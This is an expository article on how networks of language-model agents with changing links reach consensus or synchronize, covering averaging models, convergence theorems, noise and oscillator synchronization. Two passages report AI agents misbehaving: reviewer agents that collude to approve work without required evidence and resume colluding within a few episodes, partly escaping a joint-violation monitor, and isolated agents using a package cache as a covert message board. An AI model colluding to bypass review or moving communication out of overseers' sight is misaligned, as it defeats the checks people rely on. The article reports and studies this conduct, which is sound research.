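# Collective behavior of AI agent networks whose communication structure keeps changing

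## What does it mean for a network of AI agents to keep changing?

A network of AI agents is a group of programs that read one another's messages and act on what they read. Each agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. In each round, the model receives text and produces a reply or an action, such as running a command, and it keeps some memory of earlier rounds. Developers link agents so that the agents can divide up programming work, check one another's answers or simulate societies. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, agents interact with agents that other people run. In many of these groups the links keep changing. An agent that reads messages from three others in one round may read messages from two different ones in the next, and some agents may have stopped running by then.

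The links matter because agents can spread both mistakes and corrections through them. Mathematicians have long studied changing networks in which agents average their neighbors' values, oscillators interact, or infections spread. Their theorems hold for any system that meets the assumptions, but language-model agents meet them only roughly, and most experiments with such agents keep the links fixed. A claim about a changing network of AI agents may therefore rest on a proof about a simplified model, a measurement from a network whose links changed, or an inference from experiments with fixed links, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

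### From a message to a matrix

A language model computes its output from its context, the text it receives as input, so adding a message to the context can change the next reply. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about the simplest version of this. From the second round on, each agent's prompt contained the line "Here is what others have said", then the other agents' posts, then an instruction to combine them with its own earlier opinion. An experimenter can build any network by choosing which messages each agent's prompt includes. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a ring, a star and a full broadcast differed in which players' messages the prompt displayed, and in one variant the agents received fewer messages with no hint that any were missing.

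A communication graph shows the agents as points, with an arrow from each sender to each receiver. Suppose agents A, B and C estimate how many hours a software migration will take. A starts at 20, B at 40 and C at 120. B exchanges messages with both A and C, who never hear from each other. To turn the drawing into arithmetic, give each agent a row of weights that add up to 1 and state how much it counts each agent's current view, its own included. The three rows form the weight matrix W. In the French-DeGroot model, which *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, presents as the first continuous model of opinion formation, every agent moves in each round to its weighted average. If the links change, the weights need a date too:

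x(t+1) = W(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the list of views in round t. The table gives W for the fixed links just described, and for a changing version in which A and B talk in odd rounds while B and C talk in even ones.

| Weights on A, B, C | Fixed links | Odd rounds | Even rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of A | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Row of B | ¼, ½, ¼ | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ |
| Row of C | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, ½, ½ |

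With fixed links, the three estimates are 30, 55 and 80 after one round, then 42.5, 55 and 67.5, and they approach 55. This is a weighted average of the starting views in which B counts double, because both other agents listen to B. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result for fixed weights: if a path of links leads from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own current opinion, all agents approach the same weighted average of their initial opinions. With alternating links, the same agents with the same starting views have estimates of 30, 30 and 120 after one round, then 30, 75 and 75, then 52.5, 52.5 and 75, and they approach 60 instead of 55.

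Agents are in consensus when they all hold the same view or use the same convention, whether or not it is right. Synchronization differs in that the agents keep changing, but in step. An agent never changes its view if its row always has a 1 for itself and 0 elsewhere, as A's does in even rounds. Several such agents that push the same convention form a committed minority, and the critical mass is the share of the network they must make up to overturn the others' convention.

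In the alternating version, no single round connects all three agents, but combining the links from two successive rounds gives a union graph that is the connected line A–B–C. The union graph leaves out the order of the links, so it doesn't show that A's starting estimate reaches C through B by the end of round two, while C's doesn't reach A until round three.

W summarizes the effect of the messages. Language models don't compute these averages, and the fit varies. Using software to score each post for sentiment, He and colleagues fitted fixed weights to 20-round discussions among five copies of a model. The average weight on an agent's own previous view ranged from 0.14 for Mistral Large to 0.34 for Qwen 2.5, both older models. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) adds an error term to the changing-link version to account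 for model behavior that averaging doesn't capture.

### Who redraws the links

In some teams, a program changes the links between agents as they work. In *DyTopo* (Lu, Hu et al., 2026), each agent writes two short descriptions every round, one of what it needs and one of what it can offer. Software converts the descriptions into vectors and opens a link wherever an offer and a need are similar enough. A Developer agent that has finished a module may stop asking for interface specifications and start asking for test cases, so it receives messages from different agents. A private message enters the receiver's memory for the next round only if the link is active. Teams that choose links this way are less common than the word "dynamic" in the literature suggests. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli et al., 2026) compares ten earlier methods for designing agent graphs, seven of which do not reselect links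 between rounds once the agents are working.

Agents can also choose their own partners. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight language-model agents played 16 rounds of a game in which each could pay to benefit its neighbors. After each round, the software offered agents either a current neighbor to keep or remove, or an agent they weren't linked to, whom they could add or skip. When the network included four different models and began as a random graph, the average number of links per agent rose from 2.5 to 5.

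Turnover, meaning agents joining and leaving, changes a network even when the links stay the same. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work and had begun approving it without the evidence their rules required. Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a new agent on the same link. If the group grows or shrinks instead, the matrix W gains or loses a row and a column.

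*Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Martin, 2017) proves that agents who average their values in random pairs never reach consensus if members of the group keep being replaced. In its model, each event has probability p of replacing a random agent with a newcomer, whose value has variance σ². Otherwise, two random agents average their values. In a large group, the expected variance of the values settles at pσ², so if one event in twenty is a replacement, about 5 percent of the newcomers' variance remains.

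### Agents that write to a shared store

Agents can communicate without addressing each other by writing to a shared store that others read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual forms: shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues. Such a store is also a network, with a link from writer to reader each time an agent opens an entry that another agent wrote. The reader creates the link by opening the entry, possibly long after it was written.

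*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small example. Four agents each received an arithmetic task and access to a shared store. The prompts presented the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. In one run, an agent could compute that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, but it had to multiply that sum by a number only another agent could work out. The other agent had that number, 39, but lacked the 34. All four agents checked the store, found it empty and saved their own results. When the two partners checked again, they read each other's entries and both submitted the correct product, 1,326.

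Two independently built versions of the experiment gave similar results. With a shared store, both partners answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they never both answered correctly. The links also depended on an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs, compared with all 50 when the instruction was included. These links formed while the agents worked, and the channel is realistic, since in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used a software-package cache as a message board.

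The same small run shows that an arrow between two agents does not prove that one influenced the other. A third agent, working on the eighth term of a sequence, opened an entry with a fitting name and found 77, which was the fourth agent's correct answer to a different sequence. It judged the value wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws two graphs, one for what each agent has seen and one for what shaped its view. Only the graph of influence belongs in W(t), and it is much harder to observe.

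### How many partners, and for how long

An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and an agent with very many links is a hub. Hubs can arise without anyone planning them through preferential attachment, in which new links go mostly to agents that already have many. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) is about networks that agents grow by their own choices. In a changing network, degree has to be measured over a stated time span, because an agent with one partner per round may have had dozens by the end of the day.

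Some pairs of agents can stay in contact even as the network around them changes. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same world, in which 50 agents could contact whomever they liked. Early contact was broad, and most pairs then fell silent. But a pair that had been in touch for seven hourly windows in a row had a nearly 0.9 chance of staying in touch in the next.

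At the other extreme, each agent in a fully reshuffled network keeps the same number of partners but gets new ones before every interaction. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a close example among machines that train language models. The software arranges the machines in a new random circle each round, and each machine exchanges data with its nearest neighbors in the circle.

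The effect of rewiring depends on how fast it happens relative to how fast agents change their views. In the migration example, if the link between A and B lasts 100 rounds before switching to B and C, A and B agree on 30 hours after the first round, the next 99 rounds change nothing, and C remains at 120. If the link switches every round instead, the highest and lowest estimates are less than 0.2 hours apart after ten rounds. Agents that shift their views only a little per round would respond to such fast switching roughly as if all the links were present at once, each with reduced weight.

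Hendrickx and Martin point out that treating membership as fixed is reasonable only when agents rarely join or leave on the time scale of the process under study. This condition is harder to meet in large groups, because with more agents it is more likely that at least one will fail in any given interval.

### Errors, drift and coordinated misbehavior

An error is a false statement or faulty piece of work that an agent produces and other agents may adopt. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents pass on incorrect information as if it were reliable. It also describes a fault specific to changing networks, in which messages go to the wrong recipients because the links have not been updated to match what the agents currently know and need. Researchers measure how an error spreads by planting one and tracking it. The reproduction number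 is the average number of further agents to which one agent passes the error. If it is above 1, the error spreads.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that planted faults in messages over 29,000 executions. Of the resulting failures, 21 percent gave no immediate signal, so counting only visible failures would miss them. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53 percent of tasks, against about 3 percent for sequential and hierarchical teams, because the evidence remained available through another path. The experiment compared team structures, so applying its results to links that change mid-task is an inference.

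Drift is a gradual shift in the agents' shared views or values that nobody asked for. It may happen without any identifiable error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes messages whose meaning shifts over several rounds although no single step is obviously wrong. Researchers can detect drift by asking the same agents the same questions at intervals, but the questions could change the agents. Alisch and colleagues avoided this by copying each agent's complete state at eleven checkpoints over 65 hours and testing the copies outside the running world. To attribute a shift to the network, researchers must also compare the agents with others that ran for the same length of time with different links or no links.

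Coordinated misbehavior is when several agents jointly do something their developers or users did not permit. Cahyono measured it as the share of episodes in which both agents approved work against the rule, and separately recorded how often each agent did so. After one agent in a pair was replaced and the reward for approving was switched off, the joint rate dropped to zero in all three models tested, because the new agent always refused. The remaining agent still approved such work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, so a monitor that tracked only joint violations would have wrongly shown the problem as fixed. When the reward continued, many pairs were colluding again within five episodes.

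### Agreement is not accuracy

The averaging rule reduces disagreement, which is different from all of these measures. If the migration really takes 60 hours, the alternating links have turned three wrong estimates into right ones. If it takes 120 hours, C was right at the start, and the same messages in the same order have replaced the group's only correct estimate with a wrong one. Because links transmit mistakes in the same way as corrections, nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the estimates converge.

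If the starting estimates are independent and equally noisy, the final estimate is on average as accurate as a plain average of N estimates, where N is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Alternating links give each agent a weight of one third, so N = 3. The fixed links give B twice the weight of each other agent, so N is about 2.7. Liu and colleagues call N the effective sample size. They prove, for a simplified averaging model on a fixed graph, that it can stay at or below 8 in a population of any size if nearly all attention goes to one dominant source, so a thousand such agents may agree perfectly on an estimate no more accurate than the average of eight independent ones.

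## When do agents agree although their links keep changing?

As in the migration example, agents that average one another's views can reach consensus even if no single round's links connect them all. The general condition concerns the union graph over several rounds. Tsitsiklis proved the main theorem in a 1984 doctoral thesis on decentralized decision making. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse introduced its usual form in 2003 in work on groups of moving agents, and Moreau weakened its conditions in 2005. All three works cover changing networks directly, but their proofs assume that agents average, which language-model agents do only roughly.

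### What the links have to do

Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, state the theorem for the averaging rule x(t+1) = W(t) x(t). It has three conditions:

- Each agent always gives its own current view a weight of at least α, a fixed number above 0.
- Each agent gives every other agent either a weight of at least α or no weight at all.
- There is a number B such that, in every successive block of B rounds, the union graph contains a path of arrows from each agent to each other agent.

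All views then approach a single value, which depends on the starting views and on the order of the links. The condition on an agent's own view rules out endless swapping. If A holds 0 and B holds 12, and each adopts the other's view, they hold 12 and 0 after one round, 0 and 12 after two, and so on.

Suppose agents A, B and C score the severity of a software fault, starting at 0, 6 and 12 respectively. In the two-way version, the links alternate as in the migration example. A and B average their scores in odd rounds, and B and C average theirs in even rounds. In the one-way version, A listens to B in odd rounds and B listens to C in even rounds, with no other links. The agent that listens moves its score halfway to the score it hears.

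| After round | Two-way: A, B, C | Gap | One-way: A, B, C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 12 | 12 | 0, 6, 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 12 | 9 | 3, 6, 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 3, 7.5, 7.5 | 4.5 | 3, 9, 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.25, 5.25, 7.5 | 2.25 | 6, 9, 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.25, 6.375, 6.375 | 1.125 | 6, 10.5, 12 | 6 |

With two-way links, two agents have the same score after every round. The next exchange moves one of them halfway to the third agent, so the gap between the highest and lowest score halves each round from the second round on. The scores always add up to 18, so all three approach 6.

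With one-way links, all three agents end at 12, because C never moves and the others can only move toward it. These links don't meet the third condition, since no path leads from A to another agent, but they do meet a weaker one. Moreau (2003), in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, a preprint of the 2005 paper, proves that consensus requires only that in every time interval of some fixed length, some agent can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. That agent may differ from one interval to the next.

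This condition fails over a stretch of time exactly when the network contains two separate groups that each hear nothing from outside. Consensus is therefore still possible when a single agent listens to nobody, but the other agents must adopt its view. If two such agents hold different views, consensus is impossible.

One-way links are common among AI agents, for example when one agent reads another's entry in a shared store. Opening links by relevance, as DyTopo does, doesn't by itself ensure that some agent reaches all others within a fixed number of rounds.

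Moreau's version requires only that an agent's new view lie strictly between the lowest and highest of the views it takes in, including its own, and depend continuously on them, rather than equal an exact average. The weights can change with the round and with the views, which makes the result more relevant to language models than a theorem about fixed weights. It still doesn't cover an agent that copies the most extreme view it hears or ends a discussion more extreme than anyone was at the start.

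The outcome is very different when agents copy extreme values instead of averaging. *Finite-time and Asymptotic Convergence of Distributed Averaging and Maximizing Algorithms* (Shi and Johansson, 2012) studies agents that adopt the highest value they hear. On a fixed network, all of them reach the highest starting value after finitely many rounds if and only if every agent can reach every other. In the two-way example, all three agents would hold C's score of 12 after round three, so two-way links let A and B moderate C's score only if the agents average.

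### Why the gap keeps shrinking

The proof rescales the views so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and tracks the gap between them. Each new view is an average of earlier views, so it can't fall outside their range, and the gap can't grow.

Now take an agent that starts at 1. It gives its own view a weight of at least α, and no view is below 0, so it holds at least α after one round, at least α² after two, and at least αᵗ after t rounds. Any agent that listens to it gets the same minimum, and so does any agent that listens to that one. Count all these agents as reached. In each block of B rounds, the union graph has a path from the reached agents to the rest, so at least one more agent joins them. After (n−1)B rounds, all n agents have been reached, and the lowest view has risen from 0 to at least α^((n−1)B). The gap is now at most

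1 − α^((n−1)B)

times its original size. The same argument applies to the next (n−1)B rounds, and to the next. Multiplying the gap again and again by a fixed number below 1 brings it as close to 0 as anyone likes.

In the two-way example, α is ½, n is 3 and B is 2, so the proof guarantees that the gap shrinks by at least one sixteenth in four rounds. The gap actually shrinks by more than nine tenths. The guarantee is weak because it covers the worst possible order of links.

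Under Moreau's weaker condition, the agent that reaches everyone may change from one stretch to the next, so the proof counts the agents at the two ends of the range instead. An agent that has left an end can't return to it by averaging. The agent that reaches everyone can't be at both ends, so during each stretch at least one agent must leave an end where that agent is not. After n−1 stretches, one end is empty and the range has shrunk.

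### How extra messages can prevent agreement

The guaranteed shrinkage depends on B. If the agents take longer and longer to reach one another, α^((n−1)B) approaches 0 and the proof no longer works. Moreau proves that agents with two-way links still reach consensus as long as the links from any round onward, taken together, connect them all, even if each contact takes longer to arrive than the one before. If the links are one-way, the agents may never agree under the same condition.

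Moreau shows this with three agents. Lorenz (2011), in *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals*, gives a slightly simplified version, which runs in cycles. In cycle s:

1. B listens to A for s rounds, while A listens to nobody.
2. A and B average their views once.
3. B listens to C for s rounds, while C listens to nobody.
4. B and C average their views once.

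In every cycle, each agent has a route to every other. A starts at 0, and B and C start at 12. In the first cycle, B listens to A and moves to 6, and then their exchange puts both at 3. B next listens to C and moves to 7.5, and their exchange puts both at 9.75. The gap between A and C falls from 12 to 6.75 in this cycle, but only to about 5.2 in the second and about 4.5 in the third. A settles near 4.4 and C near 8.4, while B moves back and forth between them forever.

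A and C can influence each other only through B, and B's long spells of listening to one of them erase most of what it learned from the other. After B listens to A for s rounds, its distance from A is only 1/2ˢ of what it was, so A barely moves when the two then exchange views. The amounts by which A and C approach each other shrink so quickly that their total stays below the original gap.

Without the spells of listening, the agents would reach agreement, because A and B would exchange views, then B and C would, and the gap would halve each round as in the two-way example. Moreau points out that more communication can therefore destroy consensus, which can happen only when links are one-way and change over time. If A also listened to B during their long spell together, the two would agree after one round, the remaining rounds would change nothing, and B would take their joint view to C.

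The agents still reach consensus if the spells lengthen slowly enough. Lorenz proves this for spells that grow only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, for example by one round each time the number of cycles grows tenfold. Each cycle closes some fraction of the gap, and the gap vanishes if these fractions add up to infinity. With spells of s rounds, the fractions halve from cycle to cycle, so their sum is finite.

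A strict bound on the waiting time is hard to guarantee in practice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) note in *Critical Connectivity and Fastest Convergence Rates of Distributed Consensus with Switching Topologies* that if links fail at random, however rarely, a network that runs forever will eventually exceed any bound. Random failures need not prevent consensus, though. In *Convergence of type-symmetric and cut-balanced consensus seeking systems (extended version)*, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2011) cite a theorem by Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie for links generated by a random process with stable statistics. Under this theorem, the agents reach consensus with probability 1 if and only if some agent can reach all the others in the average graph.

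### Balanced influence

Two-way links remove the need for a time bound, but so does a weaker condition, which Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis call cut-balance. However the agents are divided into two groups, if someone in one group listens to someone in the other during a round, then someone in the other group must listen to someone in the first during the same round. The two links can join different pairs of agents, so a ring in which A listens to B, B to C and C to A satisfies the condition although no two agents listen to each other. The one-way example violates it, because B listens to C and C listens to nobody.

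Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis prove that if the agents also meet the two conditions on weights, every agent's view settles on some value, whatever the network's connectivity. Two agents settle on the same value if they are joined by a chain of links that recur forever.

The proof shows why waiting does no harm. Take the agents whose views are above some minimum. If none of them listens to anyone outside this set, their minimum stays the same, however many rounds pass. If one of them listens to an outsider, the minimum may drop by a factor of α, but balance requires that some outsider listens to one of them in the same round, so the set gains a member. The minimum can therefore drop at most n−1 times before it applies to everyone. In Moreau's example, B listens to C round after round while C listens to nobody, so the minimum keeps dropping and the set gains no members.

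For agents to agree in continuous time, the influence that flows back has to be at least a fixed proportion of the influence that flows out. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis construct three agents in which the outer two always give the middle one some weight, but less and less of it. One outer agent settles at 3, the other settles at −3, and the middle one swings between −1 and 1 forever. Making the weights fade more slowly only stretches the same motion over a longer time. *Consensus in Multiagent Systems under communication failure* (2024) describes a similar case with four agents in a line. The total influence along each link is unlimited in both directions, but the agents still don't reach consensus. They would if the influence along each link were equally strong in both directions at every moment.

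Since influence is much harder to observe than messages, a log that shows traffic in both directions is only weak evidence of balance.

Balance also doesn't guarantee that all agents will agree. If the links between two halves of a team disappear permanently after round 50, each half can settle on its own view. The theorem even covers agents that choose whom to listen to based on their current views, and these agents may end up in separate groups with different views.

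### How long agreement takes

The proofs above show that agents will agree eventually, which may be far too late to matter. In the simple proof, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of agents. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms*, prove a much better bound for agents whose degree stays the same. The links are two-way, each agent gives equal weight to itself and to each neighbor, and the union graph of every block of B rounds connects everyone. An agent may have no links in some rounds, but whenever it has any, it must have its usual number. The gap then shrinks to a fraction ε of its starting size within

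B + 4n³B ln(2n/ε)

rounds. This is polynomial in the number of agents, so doubling the group multiplies the time by a little over 8. The two-way example qualifies, since each agent has either one link or none. For a gap of 1 percent of the original, the formula gives 1,384 rounds, while the three agents need only eight.

Keeping each agent's number of links constant helps because it preserves a weighted average of the views, in which each agent counts in proportion to its number of links plus one. The order in which the links change doesn't affect this average, so the agents' final value can be calculated from the start. A hub with nine links counts five times as much as an agent with one, so if the hub is wrong, the group will adopt a large part of its error.

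If agents can swap degrees, the time may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Cao, Spielman and Morse found this in unpublished work, and Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis give a short proof. Suppose n agents are split into two halves. In each round, one agent in each half is a hub, linked to everyone else in its half and to the other hub. After each round, the next agent in each half becomes the hub. The list of degrees is the same in every round, and every round's graph connects all the agents. Yet reducing the gap to a quarter can take at least 2^(n/2)/8 rounds.

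An agent learns the other half's view only while it is a hub. It then becomes an ordinary member and listens only to its own half's current hub, so what it retains of that view halves each round. By the time it is a hub again and the others listen to it, almost nothing is left. The lower bound is four rounds with ten agents, 131,072 with 40, and about 140 trillion with 100. If degrees are constant and the graph is connected in each round, 100 agents need at most about 27 million rounds. Under this rule, rotating each team's coordinator could delay agreement between two large teams almost indefinitely, even though it looks like a fair way to share influence.

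With one-way links, even a small group can be slow to agree. In their paper on convergence speed, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis describe two camps with opposite views. An envoy from each camp listens to the other envoy once, then listens only to its own camp for several rounds before the camp listens to it. As in Moreau's example, those rounds erase nearly all of the other camp's influence on the envoy before it can pass it on. With ten agents and a cycle of five rounds, each cycle closes about 0.05 percent of the gap between the camps, so halving the gap takes roughly 6,500 rounds.

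The averaging rule causes part of these delays. The same paper gives a different rule for two-way links that change arbitrarily, as long as each block of B rounds connects everyone. Each agent offers to transfer half the difference in values to its lowest-valued neighbor, if that neighbor's value is below its own. Each agent accepts only the largest offer it receives. The total never changes, so the agents approach the exact average of their starting values. This takes time at most proportional to Bn³ ln(1/ε), even if each agent's number of neighbors keeps changing. In the two-way example, this rule and plain averaging give the same numbers. A program that stores the agents' estimates as numbers could follow this rule exactly, but agents that only exchange prose probably couldn't.

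A schedule that keeps two halves of a group apart delays corrections for as long as it delays errors.

### What noise does

So far, agents have received each other's views without error. Now suppose that two agents keep averaging their views, but in each round they misread each other by independent random amounts w₁ and w₂, each with mean 0 and variance σ². If their current views are x₁ and x₂, their new views are (x₁ + x₂ + w₁)/2 and (x₁ + x₂ + w₂)/2. These differ by (w₁ − w₂)/2, which has variance σ²/2, so the agents stay close but never agree completely.

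The two agents stay close to each other, but the average of their views drifts. It changes by (w₁ + w₂)/4 in each round, which adds σ²/8 to its variance. If a typical misreading is 1 point, the agents typically differ by about 0.7 points, but after 200 rounds their average has typically moved 5 points from where it started. This is the simplest form of drift, and it happens even though neither agent is biased.

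The standard remedy for noise is to have agents respond less and less to one another. In the model of Chen and colleagues, each agent moves toward the noisy views it receives by a step of size a(t), which the designer sets in advance. The steps must shrink fast enough to limit the accumulated noise, but slowly enough for the agents to close the gap between their views. Steps proportional to 1/t meet both conditions when the agents are in regular contact, because the sum of 1/t is infinite while the sum of 1/t² is finite.

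Consensus is harder to guarantee when agents are in contact less often. Chen and colleagues let the time needed to connect the whole network grow in proportion to t^δ, and assume that each agent gives out as much total weight as it takes in. They prove that some schedule of steps always leads to consensus if δ is at most 1/2, but that for any larger δ there are sequences of links for which no schedule works.

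A rough calculation shows where the 1/2 comes from. If the steps shrink like 1/t^γ, the accumulated noise stays finite only if γ is above 1/2. The progress toward agreement per round is about 1/t^(γ+δ), which sums to infinity only if γ + δ is at most 1. Some γ meets both conditions if δ is below 1/2, and a slightly finer choice of steps covers δ = 1/2. Chen and colleagues point out that without noise, balanced networks need no such limit on how slowly contacts recur.

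Noise also limits how fast agents can agree. With the best possible links and steps, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/t, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds. In the worst networks that the condition allows, it falls only in proportion to 1/t^(1−2δ). If δ is ¼, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many rounds.

Agents can also fail to agree because they reduce the weight they give to others' views too quickly. Shi and Johansson prove this for agents that mix their own view with the lowest and highest views around them, all using the same weights. If the agents' own weight in round k is ηₖ, the gap between the highest and lowest views in the network after that round is at least ηₖ times what it was before. The agents can reach consensus only if the weights they leave for others, 1 − ηₖ, add up to infinity. If these weights are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and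 so on, at least half of the original gap always remains, even if every agent hears every other in every round.

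## How does the speed of switching affect synchronized behavior?

Agents that average their views keep them unchanged while they receive no messages, so if influence is balanced, a long gap in communication only delays agreement. Oscillators, however, keep moving when the links between them are off. Two clocks with different speeds then drift apart, and so do two chaotic systems, even identical ones, because chaos magnifies tiny differences in their states. Links therefore have to pull oscillators together faster than they drift apart, and how long each link stays off matters.

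### Two oscillators and a blinking link

The standard model of oscillators with different speeds is the Kuramoto model. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026), a study of training jobs that share a power cap, gives it as

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is oscillator i's position in its cycle, ωᵢ its own speed, K the coupling strength and N the number of oscillators. For two oscillators, subtracting one equation from the other shows how the faster one's lead φ changes:

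dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The difference in speed, Δω, increases the faster oscillator's lead, and the link can pull it back with a strength of at most K. If K is greater than Δω, the lead settles where the two effects cancel. The oscillators are then locked, meaning they move at the same pace a fixed distance apart. If K is smaller, they slip, meaning the faster one repeatedly laps the slower one.

Let Δω = 1 and K = 3. If the link switches on and off so fast that the lead barely changes during each on or off period, only the average pull matters.

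| Link | Average coupling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 3 | Locked, lead of 19 degrees |
| On half the time, fast blinking | 1.5 | Locked, lead of about 42 degrees |
| On a quarter of the time, fast blinking | 0.75 | Slips, one lap every 9.5 time units |
| On for 3 time units, then off for 3 | 1.5 | Slips, one lap every 6 time units |

In the last row, the average coupling is strong enough for the pair to lock, but the link blinks too slowly. While the link is off, the faster oscillator's lead grows by 1 radian per time unit. When the link returns, the faster oscillator is more than half a lap ahead, so the link pulls it forward to complete the lap. The pair therefore slips a full lap slightly more often than it would with no link, which is once every 6.3 time units. With equal on and off spells, the two lock only if each spell is shorter than about 2.3 time units.

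The link that is on a quarter of the time cannot synchronize the two agents it connects, however fast it switches. Its pull never exceeds 3, so it averages at most 0.75, which is less than the difference between the agents' speeds.

### The master stability function

For a network of identical oscillators, a general equation is

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + K Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(t) P(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the full state of oscillator i, F describes how that state changes without any links, aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 while a link joins i and j and 0 otherwise, and P selects the variables the links act on. To find out whether the oscillators stay in step, mathematicians introduce small differences between their states and check whether those differences shrink.

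On a fixed network with two-way links, any small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, such as one half of the network running ahead of the other. The links oppose each pattern with a strength λ that depends only on the graph. Each λ is an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a table with each oscillator's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each link. Two linked oscillators have a single pattern, the difference between them, with λ = 2. A disconnected network has at least one pattern with λ = 0, because no link keeps its separate parts from drifting apart.

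The master stability function, which Pecora and Carroll introduced in 1998, gives the long-run growth rate Λ(α) of a pattern that the links oppose with total strength α = Kλ. The oscillators stay in step if Λ is negative for every pattern. Researchers can compute Λ(α) once for a kind of oscillator and then need only the λs of each network.

If the oscillators had no motion of their own, as in consensus, Λ(α) would be −α, and any connected network would synchronize. Jeter and Belykh (2015) explain in *Synchronization in On-Off Stochastic Networks* that the curve can take two different forms for other systems. Lorenz systems, a standard example of chaos, stay synchronized whenever the coupling exceeds a threshold. When Rössler oscillators, another standard example, are linked only through their x variable, they lose synchrony if the coupling is too weak or too strong.

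### When the average network is a good guide

Stilwell, Bollt and Roberson (2006) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Fast Switching Synchronization in Time Varying Network Topologies* that identical oscillators stay synchronized on a changing network if they would do so on its time-averaged version and the network switches fast enough. In the averaged network, every link is always on, with a strength equal to the share of time the real link is on. The changing network does not have to be connected at any given moment.

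The theorem requires the average network to be the same over every time interval of some fixed length, and each oscillator to give out as much influence as it receives at every moment. It covers only small departures from the common motion. In the proof, the average network's stabilizing effect over one cycle of changes shrinks in proportion to the cycle's length, while the error from ignoring the order of the links shrinks with the square of that length. The stabilizing effect is therefore larger than the error when the cycle is short enough.

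Stilwell and colleagues studied Rössler oscillators whose network cycled through five graphs, none of them connected. Their proof guaranteed synchronization only if the network switched about three million times faster than a speed that already worked in simulation.

In *Blinking model and synchronization in small-world networks with a time-varying coupling*, Belykh, Belykh and Hasler (2004) studied oscillators arranged in a ring, with permanent links between near neighbors. In each short interval, each remaining pair is linked with probability p, independently of all other pairs and intervals. They prove that the oscillators synchronize with probability 1 from any starting state if the coupling is above a bound calculated from the average network and the intervals are short enough. The proof applies to oscillators, such as Lorenz systems, whose synchronization is not disrupted by strong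 coupling.

In this model, a few brief contacts greatly reduce the coupling needed for synchronization. With 30 Lorenz systems and p = 0.01, only about four of the 405 possible shortcuts are on at any moment, yet in simulation they cut the coupling needed from 175 to about 29. Fixed shortcuts may all fall within one small group and help little, whereas blinking ones soon move elsewhere. Blinking shortcuts are still a poor substitute for the ring, because without it the bound on the coupling is inversely proportional to p, so rare contacts would have to be very strong.

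### When the average network misleads

Jeter and Belykh (2015) simulated networks of oscillators that synchronized when the connections switched at intermediate speeds, even though neither the individual snapshots of the network nor their average could keep the oscillators in step. Jeter and Belykh called these ranges of speed "windows of opportunity". *Rate-selective synchronization in switching networks* (Jeter, Boateng and colleagues, 2026) explains why these windows exist.

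The smallest example is a pair of Rössler oscillators with a link of strength 11 that is on half the time. The average strength of 5.5 is too high for these oscillators to synchronize, so fast switching fails. They synchronize when each spell lasts 1 time unit, but not when it lasts 0.1 or 3.

The link acts only on x. While it is on, it removes almost any difference in x at once, but a difference in y survives and grows by about 5 percent per time unit. While the link is off, the oscillators' rotation turns the difference in y into a difference in x, which the link can remove when it comes back on. Spells of 1 time unit allow about a sixth of a turn, and according to the simplified equations of Jeter and colleagues, the difference shrinks to about 56 percent of its size in each on-off cycle. Spells of 3 time units allow nearly half a turn, which returns the difference to y with its sign reversed,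 and the difference grows by about a third per cycle. Spells of 0.1 time units allow hardly any rotation.

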